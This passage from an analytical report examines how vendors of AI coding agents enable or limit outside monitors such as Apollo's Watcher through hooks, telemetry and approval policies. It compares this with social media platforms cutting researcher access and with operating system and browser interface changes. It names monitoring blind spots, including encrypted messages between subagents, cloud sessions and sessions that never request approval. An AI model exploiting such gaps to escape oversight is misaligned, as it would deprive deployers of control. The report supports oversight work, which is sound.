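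These errors would matter in an investigation, where a company often wants to know first who approved the action and when. They are also avoidable. GitHub Copilot CLI, another coding agent, logs the developer's answer, and Watcher records the correct time for it.

Some Codex sessions run under a policy that never requests approval, so Watcher can't review actions before they happen or stop them. It still records these sessions and can summarise them afterwards. OpenAI sensibly offers this policy because an automated job running overnight can't wait for a person to answer. A deployer needs to know which of its sessions use it.

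Google's move from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI is an example of ordinary product turnover. Watcher does not support Gemini CLI through Aperture. It can still record the traffic, but one conversation may appear as several sessions. Watcher has experimental support for Antigravity through the Gemini API and none through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. Google may well have replaced Gemini CLI for reasons unrelated to monitoring, but the maker of a monitor has to do the same work either way.

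Monitoring is also limited by Apollo's own resources. Its table for Aperture covers 14 agents and apps and seven ways of connecting to models, and marks many of the combinations as experimental, meaning Apollo expects them to work but has not fully tested them. In Claude Code, Watcher cannot yet distinguish a person's prompts from other prompts, though it can in Codex and Copilot CLI. Apollo describes this as a gap in its own integration. A list of everything a monitor misses would therefore overstate how much vendors have withheld.

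### Access to models

Vendors also decide who may use their models, and they have sometimes cut off competitors. In June 2025 Windsurf, a rival coding tool, lost most of the direct access to Claude models it had been buying from Anthropic. Press reports at the time said OpenAI planned to acquire Windsurf. In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI to use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

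Neither case involved an outside monitor. But the maker of a monitor that uses a Claude model to check Codex, or a GPT model to check Claude Code, is also a customer of a company whose product it criticises. If it lost access to that model, it would have to test a new one and reset the monitor's thresholds. The model would still be easier to replace than a hook, because several companies sell capable models, while only the vendor can supply events from inside its own harness.

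### The growth of hooks

Vendors have also added many features that monitors can use. At the start of 2025, a company that wanted to check each command before an agent ran it would have had to build much of the connection itself. Claude Code gained hooks in mid-2025, and Cursor, another widely used coding tool, did so that autumn. Codex had them by May 2026. Watcher now also uses hooks in GitHub Copilot CLI.

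The changelog in which Anthropic (2026) lists updates to Claude Code shows how this work continues. Between 30 October and 10 November 2026, at least six entries changed how hooks behave or how telemetry reports them:

| Date | Change | Effect on an outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Hooks can select commands run by a tool that watches background output, as they already could for ordinary shell commands | More precise coverage |
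| 30 October | In Cowork cloud sessions that use auto mode, a hook's approval of a call to a connected outside service no longer counts | The monitor cannot approve these calls by itself |
| 3 November | Hooks in the Agent SDK can block an action if they fail | Stronger blocking |
| 6 November | Hooks that run after a tool call also run if a new message interrupts the turn | A more complete record |
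| 9 November | In Cowork cloud sessions, hooks can no longer replace a user's answer to a question or the text of an agreed plan | The monitor cannot rewrite this text |
| 9 November | In sessions with no user present, telemetry leaves two built-in hooks out of some of its counts | The reported number of hooks falls |

Three of these changes help monitors, two restrict them, and one changes a number. None adds or removes a hook event. The restrictions are mild because they limit a hook's ability to approve actions or rewrite text, but not its ability to observe or to refuse actions. They may make oversight safer, since a faulty or malicious hook could otherwise approve a harmful action or change what the user had said.

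Twelve days of updates cannot establish a trend, but they show how much a monitor's maker has to keep up with. Even the change to the counts could cause confusion, because a deployer that tracks the number of hooks in its telemetry might see a sudden drop and think its monitor had stopped working.

Other updates from the same period helped deployers in small ways. Claude Code's telemetry began to report which model provider a session uses and whether it connects through a custom address, which could help a company find sessions that don't use its gateway. Claude's file tools began to prompt for approval before editing the local copy of an organisation's centrally managed settings. OpenAI has built comparable controls. Its account of running Codex internally describes rules that administrators can enforce and users cannot override. These rules apply in the desktop app, the command-line tool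 and the code editor extension.

Other updates have reduced oversight. On 9 November, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from asking permission for tool calls made by "mods", even where the user had set a rule to ask. Mods are extensions that Claude can write for Claude Code. Rules that forbid an action still apply, as do the organisation's policies. The change interrupts developers less often, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice a mistake.

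Anthropic also changed auto mode for some companies that use gateways. Auto mode can check actions on Anthropic's servers, and it used to fall back on a classifier built into Claude Code when the server check was unavailable. Since 6 November, Claude Code instead asks the user or denies the action in some of these cases. This default is cautious, and a company using an outside gateway may have more interruptions unless it lets Anthropic's servers do the checking or chooses to keep the old behaviour.

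Vendors have so far mostly expanded what monitors can access. A deployer in December 2026 can observe and block much more of what a coding agent does than it could at the start of 2025, and most of the new access came from vendors that had no legal duty to provide it. They had commercial reasons, since large companies are more likely to buy an agent that their security teams can supervise.

The losses are fewer, but they affect parts of the work that may become more important. Codex encrypts the instructions one agent gives another, and several of Watcher's gaps involve sessions that run on vendors' machines. A company that relies more on subagents and cloud sessions could therefore see a smaller share of its agents' work, even if vendors remove no hooks.

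## When social media platforms withdrew access

Social media platforms also opened their interfaces voluntarily at first. Twitter launched a free API in September 2006, six months after the service itself, and outsiders used it to build apps, art projects and experiments, according to Nieman Lab. From about 2010, many other platforms offered researchers similar access. Twitter ended its free API after more than sixteen years. Hooks in Claude Code are about a year and a half old, so their growth so far is little evidence of how long they will last.

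A withdrawal is any change a company makes that ends or reduces access outsiders relied on. The company can close an interface, or keep it running but make it less useful.

| Form of withdrawal | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Shuts the interface for everyone | Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 |
| Pricing | Charges for access that used to be free | Twitter set prices of up to $42,000 a month in 2023 |
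| Narrower eligibility | Restricts who may have access | Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle excludes most newsrooms |
| Contract terms | Forbids some uses, or requires outsiders to delete data | Twitter threatened to sue researchers who kept old datasets |
| Worse data | Removes records or fields | Twitter removed the field that showed which application had posted a tweet |
| Suspension | Disables a particular user's account | Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021 |

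### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. A personality quiz app had collected the data through Facebook's API, which in the app's early days gave developers information about a user's friends as well as the user.

Facebook began restricting the API in April, and some changes took effect the day it announced them. It said it was protecting people's information. According to *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the restrictions effectively left researchers unable to collect Facebook data systematically without breaking the company's terms.

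Facebook also supported a new programme, Social Science One, which was meant to give approved academics data. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), those who joined waited almost two years for the dataset and had no other data to check it against. Mimizuka and colleagues write that half of the dataset later turned out to be missing because of an error in producing it.

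### The suspension of the Ad Observatory researchers

The Ad Observatory at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that sent the researchers copies of the ads in their feeds and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the team stop, and on 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts.

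Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy obligations under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied publicly that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook offered researchers its own ad data instead. But the suspended team had used the same accounts for all its work, so it also lost access to Facebook's ad library interface and to CrowdTangle, although Facebook had not objected to its use of either.

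### Twitter's end of free access

Elon Musk bought Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) in October 2022. In February 2023 the company announced that free access to its API would end within a week, then postponed the deadline. On 10 February it had still not announced a price for paid access, according to Fortune (2023). Musk said scammers and people trying to manipulate opinion were using bots to abuse the free service.

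Dang (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears*, that academic users had been able to collect about 10 million tweets a month for free. The company replaced this with three paid tiers costing from $100 to $42,000 a month. Access to one million tweets a month cost $5,000 a month, so a research team would have paid $60,000 a year for a tenth of the tweets it used to get for free. A doctoral student probably couldn't afford that, though a large university might.

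Under its new terms, Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete their existing datasets, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). Deleting a dataset prevents other researchers from checking the studies based on it.

*Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) tested whether Twitter enforced its own advertising rules. The researchers identified ads partly by an API field that showed which application had posted each tweet. During data collection, they lost both that field and their free access to the API. Losing the field would have damaged the study even if the API had stayed free.

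X also took action against particular critics. In July 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about the platform, accusing the group of improperly accessing its data. X closed the account of Travis Brown, a Berlin software developer who had reported far-right influence on the platform. Brown sued X over this, according to Silicon UK's *Study: More Than 100 Research Projects Affected By X Changes*.

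Prices have continued to rise. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by the Rio de Janeiro research laboratory NetLab UFRJ, estimates that access under X's 2026 pricing costs $72,500, with a limit of 2 million posts a month.

### Reddit and Pushshift

Reddit announced limits on its API in April 2023, and they took effect on 1 July. According to *Reddit Rehab* (2025), Reddit wanted to prevent other companies from using its data to train AI models. It charged heavy users $0.24 per 1,000 calls. More than 8,500 Reddit communities closed temporarily in protest, mostly because the price threatened independent mobile apps. Apollo, an app with about 900,000 daily users, could not afford to continue.

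Researchers lost access to Pushshift, a third-party archive of Reddit posts. Its creators had released 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments by 2020, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020). Pushshift collected new material through Reddit's API and shared it with researchers, so Reddit could cut off many research teams by blocking Pushshift alone.

Reddit kept a free allowance of 100 calls a minute for registered programs. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) estimates that typical research, at 50 million calls a year, would cost about $12,000 annually at the new price. A program running around the clock could in principle make about 52 million calls a year for free. The price was therefore less of an obstacle for a patient researcher than for Apollo. The archive was harder to replace, because it held posts that people had since deleted and made years of old discussions easy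 to search.

### Meta's closure of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were getting the most reactions, comments and shares. Facebook bought it in 2016 and gave free access to newsrooms, researchers and others. It became more important after the API restrictions of 2018, because many researchers had no other permitted way to study Facebook. By mid-2024, a Google Scholar search for its name returned 2,740 results, according to *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024).

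In 2021 Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, disbanded the team that supported CrowdTangle and closed the tool to new users, according to Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API*. On 14 March 2024 Meta announced that CrowdTangle would close on 14 August. The five months' notice was the longest in any of these cases. During that time the tool still provided current data, but existing customers could not add colleagues to their accounts.

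Ortutay (2024) reported in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* that dozens of organisations had asked Meta to keep CrowdTangle running until at least January 2025, after the US presidential election, but Meta shut it down on the date it had planned.

Meta's main argument was that the Meta Content Library, launched in 2023, was a better use of its resources. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) says the new tool was designed to meet legal data-sharing requirements and the company's privacy and security standards. Meta also objected to how people used CrowdTangle, according to Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes as Meta sets a date* (2024). Journalists cited it to show what was popular on Facebook, but it didn't measure reach, the number of people who saw a post. This is a fair criticism, since a post can attract thousands of angry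 comments without being among the most widely seen. The Content Library does provide view counts.

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Newsrooms, researchers and others; no new users after 2021 | Researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions who pass an application; fact-checkers that work with Meta |
| Measure of popularity | Reactions, comments and shares | Also views |
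| Smallest accounts covered | Mainly pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers | For full access to Instagram data, 25,000 followers at first; 1,000 from November 2024; 100 from November 2025 |
| Speed | Current data | Up to four days' delay for new accounts; some view counts a week old |
| Analysis | Users could download data and use their own software | Limited downloads; researchers use the API inside a controlled environment |

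Two advocacy organisations, CAP and ISD (2024), complained before the closure that the Content Library covered too little public data and made users refresh their queries every 30 days. Meta has since fixed part of this. In August 2024 it let researchers download certain posts by well-known people and organisations, and in September it announced dashboards showing current data, according to updates to Meta's *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (2023).

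Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how much of Instagram the new Content Library covered. They set up an artificial account that followed political content and saved the posts Instagram recommended to it from July to November 2024. They could retrieve only about half of those posts from the Content Library. The rules at the time excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, which had produced 49% of the posts.

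Under the current threshold of 100 followers, the same calculation excludes only 2.5% of the posts. Bekavac and Mayer applied that threshold to their old sample rather than repeating the search, and a single politically minded account can't represent all of Instagram. But the improvement is large, and the 2024 criticism of the library's coverage is partly out of date. For one Instagram post, though, the library's API supplied 100 of the 236 data fields that Instagram sent to an ordinary user's browser. The missing fields included some that appeared to show warnings or limits on sharing. The library also allows only 1,000 queries a week.

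Meta lowered the threshold to 100 followers in November 2025, fifteen months after closing CrowdTangle. That was too late for researchers who needed wide coverage during the 2024 US election. Most newsrooms are still excluded, so better data doesn't help them.

### How much research was lost

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for researchers' access to data, surveyed CrowdTangle's users in May 2024, three months before Meta closed the tool. It received 36 responses from 34 organisations, including news outlets, universities and civil society groups, and conducted interviews. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports that 32 of the 36 respondents expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied for access to the Content Library, and four of them had received it.

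The survey is weak evidence of how much work the closure ended. CrowdTangle had tens of thousands of users, and those most worried about losing it had the most reason to respond. Respondents were also describing losses they feared, since the questions were about the future. The application figures are more concrete, but eleven applicants are too few to give a reliable acceptance rate, and some may have been accepted later. The survey does identify specific problems, such as respondents being unable to use the library to track individual influential accounts, which matters to anyone monitoring a politician for incitement to violence.

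A Canadian project that tracks news and political discussion had collected Facebook posts since early 2022, but collection stopped the day CrowdTangle closed, leaving a gap in its data. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) explains that the project's software copied posts into its own database, while CrowdTangle's replacement, the Content Library, kept the data in a secure environment. The project didn't have a system that could work with the Content Library ready in time.

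The same coalition had surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers about X in September 2023, at Reuters' request. The researchers reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Another 47 were continuing, though some could no longer collect much new data. Dang writes that most respondents who cancelled or paused their work blamed the API changes. This survey is better evidence than the CrowdTangle one because it counted projects after the change. But the coalition recruited respondents through its own members and academic mailing lists, so the figures don't measure what share of all research on X was affected.

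Legal threats also discouraged researchers. In the X survey, 104 of the 167 researchers worried about legal action over their data or findings. Those who planned to switch platforms most often chose Reddit, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with one of the people who ran the survey. Reddit had restricted its own API two months earlier.

Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, measured the loss by counting publications. They searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data from 2006 to 2024. The number had grown by a median of 25% a year, then fell by 13% after Twitter began to charge. That year's total was about 30% lower than it would have been at the old growth rate. This comparison may overstate the loss, because growth of 25% a year could not have continued indefinitely, and some researchers might have left Twitter anyway as its users changed.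 But much of the research published in 2024 probably used data collected before the cutoff, so the full effect may take longer to appear.

None of these studies measures what the public lost. The cancelled and stalled projects might have found nothing important, or one of them might have uncovered a serious problem. The loss of access also disrupted Botometer, a tool for detecting automated accounts on Twitter. Musk had cited it when he complained about the number of bots on the platform.

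### Access in 2026

In the UK, the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, a group of independent experts, published its final report on 9 September 2026 after a year of work. It concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to the data they need (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The taskforce was likely to favour more access, because a publicly funded research programme set it up and academics who want such data led it. Its examples are still informative. Researchers on a large health study in Bradford, for instance, can ask children how long they spend online but have no good way to find out what the children see there.

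The taskforce recommends three main routes, and keeping platforms' own APIs for research that needs current data:

- Researchers could collect public posts with automated tools, known as scraping. The taskforce wants clearer guidance on when this is lawful, and Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, adds that a law could later protect researchers who scrape in the public interest.
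- Users could donate their own data. The taskforce wants platforms to make this easier and more consistent.
- A new independent body, established by law, could approve researchers and manage their access to data that platforms hold privately.

The Ad Observatory shows why legal protection matters for the first two. Its volunteers chose to donate the ads they saw, and it didn't need Facebook's API to receive them, but Facebook could still punish the researchers by disabling their accounts.

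The third route would take longer. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the UK government power to create a system for giving researchers access to platform data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, set out three possible models that summer. Almost a year later, the government had not published a plan, according to the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce's *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026).

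NetLab UFRJ's *Data Not Found* (2026) compared access to 15 platforms in the EU, the UK and Brazil. According to NetLab's *Foreword*, the same companies offer meaningfully better access where regulation compels it, and access is consistently worst in Brazil. The main example of such regulation is in the EU, which has fined X for giving researchers too little access. The difference suggests that poor access elsewhere is not mainly due to technical difficulty.

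### Why the platforms did it

Many researchers and journalists believe that platforms withdraw access when it embarrasses them. CrowdTangle is the best example, and Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* argues this directly. Journalists had used CrowdTangle for years to argue that Facebook's algorithms favoured highly political posts. After the 2020 election, the tool caused a heated dispute about transparency inside the company, according to Axios' *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024). The company disbanded the CrowdTangle team the following year. When Nieman Lab asked about the closure in 2024, Meta's spokesperson specifically brought up misinformation research.

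Embarrassment probably explains why Meta stopped investing in CrowdTangle in 2021, but the company kept the tool running for about three more years. According to reports cited by Nieman Lab, it waited until it thought it could meet the EU's new rules without CrowdTangle. Meta also built a replacement, which now covers much smaller accounts and provides the view counts CrowdTangle lacked. By 2024, Meta also had an ordinary reason to close CrowdTangle, because it was neglected and overlapped with the newer product.

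The Ad Observatory case also fits the embarrassment theory. Its research examined whether Facebook disclosed political ads properly, and the Federal Trade Commission undercut the company's main legal justification. Facebook had a general policy against scraping, and an extension that copies ads could accidentally copy private information. But Facebook could have demanded a technical fix or an outside review without also taking away the team's access to the ad library.

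Privacy is the most convincing explanation for the API restrictions of 2018. Facebook was embarrassed by the scandal over how much data it had let outsiders take. The restrictions addressed a real weakness, and they applied to commercial developers as well as critics. They also badly hurt researchers, most of whom had nothing to do with the scandal.

Twitter ended free academic access mostly for financial reasons. A former employee told Reuters that the company did so because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs. The new prices applied to everyone, including people who built harmless novelty accounts. X's lawsuit and its action against Brown's account are better evidence of hostility to critics, because they singled out people who had criticised the company.

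Reddit is the clearest example of a platform reacting to AI companies. Its posts had become valuable training data, and it didn't want to give them away. *The Accountability Paradox* goes further and suggests that platforms restrict access when they launch their own AI products. It pairs X's end of free access with the arrival of X's chatbot, Grok, but the timing doesn't support that explanation, because X announced the change about nine months before Grok launched in November 2023.

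The evidence therefore strongly supports embarrassment as the motive in two of the five cases. Commercial interest or privacy better explains the other three, so a platform can cut off independent scrutiny without being particularly bothered by the scrutiny itself. Reddit's motive resembles OpenAI's most likely reason for encrypting the messages between Codex's agents.

A platform that restricts access to make money could still exempt researchers. Twitter already had a separate academic programme that checked who its users were, so it could have charged companies and kept the programme free. But exemptions need staff to review applications and answer questions, and Musk had laid off many of the people who worked on the research tools.

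## When operating system and browser makers changed the interfaces security tools used

Most of the researchers who lost access to social media platforms only needed to read data. Antivirus programs, firewalls and ad blockers need to read data and also block activity as it happens, as a blocking monitor for a coding agent does. The companies that control the interfaces these tools use often sell a competing product or have another commercial interest in the outcome.

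These companies seldom cut security tools off completely. More often, they replace an old interception point with a narrower one of their own design, as Microsoft, Apple and Google have each done. This can make computers safer, but it also gives the companies more control over what outsiders can see and stop.

### Microsoft and kernel patching

The kernel is the central part of an operating system. It launches other programs, manages their memory and handles files for them. If an ordinary program crashes, the user can restart it, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer.

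In the early 2000s, some security firms monitored Windows by changing its kernel. When a program requests an operation from Windows, such as launching another program, the kernel looks up the right function in a table. A security product could replace an entry in that table with the address of its own code, which would then run first and could block the request. This technique was especially useful for products that assessed programs by their behaviour. Microsoft said Symantec and McAfee were among the firms using undocumented methods, according to CRN's *Microsoft Stands Firm On PatchGuard*.

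Microsoft stopped security tools from modifying the kernel on 64-bit Windows with Kernel Patch Protection (PatchGuard), which shuts the computer down if it detects unauthorised changes to key parts of the kernel. It first appeared in 2005, in 64-bit versions of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. *An introduction to Kernel Patch Protection* (Field, August 2006) gave Microsoft's reasons: changes to the kernel could make Windows unstable, and malware used the same technique to hide itself.

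Security products could still use Microsoft's documented interfaces for filtering files, network traffic and changes to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. But none of the alternatives Field listed directly replaced the ability to stop one program from launching another, which Field gave as an example of a well-meant use of kernel patching.

Some people asked Microsoft to exempt security firms it knew to be trustworthy. Field replied that Windows had no reliable way to tell good software from bad, and that an attacker could bundle a trusted product with malware. Field also said that Microsoft's own security products had to use the same supported interfaces as everyone else's.

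The reliability argument was strong. Microsoft's Ben Fathi said in Computerwoche's *Fathi on draft API release for PatchGuard* that every new Windows version or service pack broke the products that patched the kernel. Microsoft also didn't apply the change to 32-bit Windows, so existing products could keep working there. eWeek accused McAfee of dishonestly implying that the change affected every version of Windows Vista, which was due later that year.

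Security firms had a better complaint about timing. Close to Vista's launch, McAfee's chief scientist said the company had received no information about replacement interfaces, according to Computerwoche's *Security firms wait for Microsoft's PatchGuard response*. Microsoft was also promoting its own new security product, Windows Live OneCare. eWeek's *What PatchGuard Really Breaks* described the immediate losses as small but warned that if a threat later appeared that only kernel patching could stop, security firms might have to wait months for Microsoft to build a new interface.

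Hines (2006) reported in *Timing Remains an Issue with Microsofts New Vista APIs* that Microsoft agreed in October 2006 to provide more interfaces. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law and had ruled against Microsoft in 2004, was following the dispute. According to a news report reposted in Geeks to Go's *Microsoft opens Vista code to security firms*, the Commission left the security firms to say whether they were satisfied. Cherry (2007), in *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published*, describes the agreement as the result of an intense public debate involving competition authorities as well as the firms.

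Microsoft published a draft of the interfaces in December 2006 and released the finished versions with Vista's first service pack in 2008, more than a year after Vista itself. Security firms gained some new interception points, but Microsoft never restored the one they had lost.

### The 2009 undertaking and the CrowdStrike failure

A parity rule requires a company to give outsiders access as good as what it gives itself or its own customers. Microsoft accepted one in December 2009, in a written undertaking that addressed the Commission's concerns in another competition case. Microsoft (2009) promised to document the Windows interfaces its own security products used and to make them available to rival products. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft could instead license it to security firms royalty-free on fair, non-discriminatory terms.

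The undertaking also included warranties for much of the technical information it covered, which other companies could enforce themselves. The Register (2009) described these warranties as an attempt to keep the Commission out of future disputes. However, the paragraph on security interfaces mentions no such warranty.

Disputes continued after the parity rule, and the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab filed competition complaints accusing Microsoft of favouring its own product, Windows Defender. Soon afterwards, in 2017, Microsoft replied without mentioning the case directly, saying that it coordinated Windows 10 releases with more than 80 outside companies, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft explains security approach* (2017).

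In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs partly in the Windows kernel, released an update it had not tested properly. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted flights and hospital appointments. PatchGuard couldn't have prevented this, because CrowdStrike used a driver, which is a permitted way to run code in the kernel, and did not need to patch the kernel itself.

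Microsoft said the 2009 agreement prevented it from closing the kernel to outside security products (Silicon UK, *Microsoft Blames 2009 EU Agreement For World’s Biggest IT Outage*). The Commission denied responsibility. Its spokesperson said Microsoft had never raised security concerns with it, before or after the outage (Stieffatre, *Microsoft blames European legislation for global computer blackout*). In September the Commission added that Microsoft was free to "adapt its security infrastructure to respond to threats" (Crofts and Hirst, 2024).

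The text of the undertaking mostly supports the Commission. Its paragraph on security interfaces doesn't mention the kernel. That paragraph would have allowed Microsoft to move every security product out of the kernel, including Defender, but not to remove rivals' products while leaving Defender inside. Microsoft's complaint about the burden had some merit, because under a parity rule it could close the kernel only after building a replacement good enough for Defender to use.

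### Windows security products outside the kernel

Microsoft began working on that replacement with other security companies in September 2024. It gave selected companies a private preview from July 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. It made the Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

The platform lets a security product run as an ordinary program, so a crash in the product is much less likely to bring down the computer. DbgMan (2026) reverse-engineered the software in *WESP*. Microsoft's driver stays in the kernel and recognises 45 types of event. A security product sends rules to the driver, which applies them to each event. Depending on the rules, the driver can notify the product, block a new program from starting, refuse a change to the registry or make a file operation fail. If a faulty rule causes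 trouble at startup, Windows has mechanisms to get the computer running again.

The platform covers most of what a security product needs to watch on a computer, but Microsoft chooses which events it reports. A company that wants an event beyond the 45 provided must ask Microsoft to add it or keep its own driver. A serious fault in Microsoft's driver could also affect every product that relies on it.

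Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight products that will adopt the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike and four others are scheduled for the first half of 2027, and Defender is due to start using the platform in preview in the first quarter. According to Cimpanu's *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (2026), Microsoft involved the other companies in the design so that nobody could accuse it of favouring Defender.

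So far, Microsoft has added an interface without removing one. Cimpanu describes the move as partial, and CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its protection in the kernel. If Microsoft later closes the kernel to outside security drivers, the most important question for its rivals will be whether it moves Defender out at the same time.

Microsoft also decides who can use the platform. DbgMan found that Windows checks a program's credentials before accepting its rules. The companies in the preview belonged to the Microsoft Virus Initiative. Microsoft's published membership rules require members to sell a product that detects, prevents and removes malicious software in real time. If Microsoft applies similar rules to the finished platform, a small company that only monitors coding agents might not qualify.

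### Apple's exemption for its own programs

Mac firewalls used to rely on kernel extensions, which run inside the macOS kernel and let a firewall inspect or block traffic from any program, including Apple's. Like a faulty Windows driver, a faulty kernel extension could crash the computer, so Apple had a good reason to move firewalls out of the kernel. In macOS Big Sur, released in late 2020, Apple dropped support for network kernel extensions. Firewall makers had to use the Network Extension framework, which sends traffic to a filter outside the kernel.

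In October 2020, while macOS Big Sur was still in testing, researchers found that Apple had exempted some of its own programs from outside network filters. SC Magazine's *Apple nixes feature that let its apps skip VPNs and firewalls* put the number at around 50. Firewalls that used these filters could not block or record traffic from the App Store, Maps, iCloud and other Apple software. Some of this traffic also bypassed VPNs, which people use to hide their internet address.

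Patrick Wardle, a security researcher quoted in *ContentFilterExclusionList Gone in macOS 11.2 Beta 2*, wrote that Apple had not told anyone about the exemptions. He found it easy to make malware send data through an exempt program and past a firewall. The exemptions hid Apple's own traffic, but they also gave attackers a way around the user's defences.

Apple said the list was a temporary response to bugs caused by dropping network kernel extensions, according to *macOS Big Sur 11.2 Beta 2 Removes Feature Letting Apple Apps Bypass*. Apple removed the list from a test version in January 2021 and from the public version on 1 February. Wollnik (2021), in *The network is back… in Big Sur*, confirmed that filters could again monitor or block all of the system's traffic, now without a kernel extension.

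Apple's explanation is plausible, since it fixed the problem within a few months. A new filtering system that mishandled traffic from basic services could have caused users serious trouble. But bugs don't explain why Apple didn't disclose the list. If it had, firewall makers could have warned their customers and looked for another way to cover the gap.

Publicity probably sped up the fix, even if Apple had always planned one. Private complaints seem to have had less effect. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *How to filter system-wide traffic with Network Extensions?*, a developer who had filed a detailed bug report was still asking someone at Apple to look at it, and another asked whether Apple had responded officially. An Apple engineer later pointed them to the change in macOS 11.2. The engineer also mentioned a similar dispute over VPN software, after which Apple added settings for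 excluding mobile network services and push notifications. Settings that developers know about handle exemptions much better than a hidden list does.

### Chrome's move to declared rules

Extensions are small programs that add features to a browser. Ad blockers and some security extensions work by stopping requests, for example when a web page tries to load an advertisement or a malicious script. Under Manifest V2, Google's older system for Chrome extensions, Chrome could pause a request while the extension's own code decided what to do. A simple version looks like this:

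```js
chrome.webRequest.onBeforeRequest.addListener(
  (request) => ({ cancel: looksDangerous(request) }),
  { urls: ["<all_urls>"] },
  ["blocking"]
);
```

`looksDangerous` could be any check the developer was able to write, such as comparing the request with earlier ones or looking for a pattern that no fixed list would contain.

Manifest V3 replaced this method, for most users, with an interface called Declarative Net Request. The extension gives Chrome its rules in advance, and Chrome applies them without running the extension's code:

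```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "action": { "type": "block" },
  "condition": {
    "urlFilter": "||malware.example^",
    "resourceTypes": ["main_frame", "script"]
  }
}
```

This rule blocks pages and scripts from one site. This kind of rule works well when the developer already knows which addresses to block, as ad blocker developers usually do. But a rule can only use the kinds of condition Google provides, so a developer who needs a new kind of check may have to wait for Google to support it. Security firms had the same worry about PatchGuard in 2006.

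Chromium Blog's *Web Request and Declarative Net Request* (2019) presented the change as part of an effort to improve users' security and privacy. Under the old method, an extension that blocked requests also received information about them, which a dishonest extension could use to track what people did online. With declared rules, an ad blocker can block requests without receiving that information.

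This is a good reason to offer declared rules but a weaker one to remove the old method. *Manifest v2 Sunset June 2025 and webRequestBlocking for Enterprise* (Rule, 2025) quotes an earlier statement that extensions would still be able to observe requests under Manifest V3. A dishonest extension with the necessary permission can therefore still spy on its users, although it can no longer use its own code to block what they load.

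There is little evidence that Google introduced Manifest V3 mainly to weaken ad blockers, although it earns most of its money from advertising and has an obvious interest in weakening them. Declared rules were designed to support ad blocking, and Google added features after developers complained. In Google's *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3*, the chief technology officer of AdGuard, which makes an ad blocker, expressed confidence that ad blockers could keep working and improving. According to Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins*, the company also cut the review time for simple updates to an extension's rules to minutes, which helps blockers keep up with new advertisements.

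The complaints also gave developers more time. Google first announced the changes in October 2018 but didn't start disabling Manifest V2 extensions until June 2024, and at first only in test versions of Chrome. By the end of March 2025, the extensions were off by default for everyone, according to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*. Google planned to remove support completely in Chrome 139, which it started preparing in June 2025.

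Google let organisations that manage their employees' or students' browsers keep using Manifest V2 extensions for longer than other users could, and let extensions that these organisations installed centrally continue to block requests with their own code. Andersen (2025) said in *Hard deadline for webRequestBlocking (Manifest V2 logic) in Enterprise/Education Policy?* that some Danish municipalities still relied on this exemption for school security in December 2025. Andersen, who makes a competing product that uses declared rules, asked Google when the exemption would end.

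The exemption avoids the problem Field raised in 2006, that Windows could not distinguish trustworthy security software from malware. Chrome doesn't need to distinguish them when an administrator has already chosen the extension. An attacker could still trick or bribe an administrator, but that is much harder than persuading one of millions of ordinary users to install a harmful extension.

### What the outsiders kept

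| Change | What outside tools lost | What they have now | What influenced the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows kernel patching, from 2005 | The ability to intercept almost any kernel function on 64-bit Windows | Documented interfaces, some of which arrived late | Complaints from security firms and attention from the European Commission |
| Windows endpoint security platform, 2026 | Nothing so far | A safer alternative to their own kernel drivers | The CrowdStrike failure and, probably, the parity rule |
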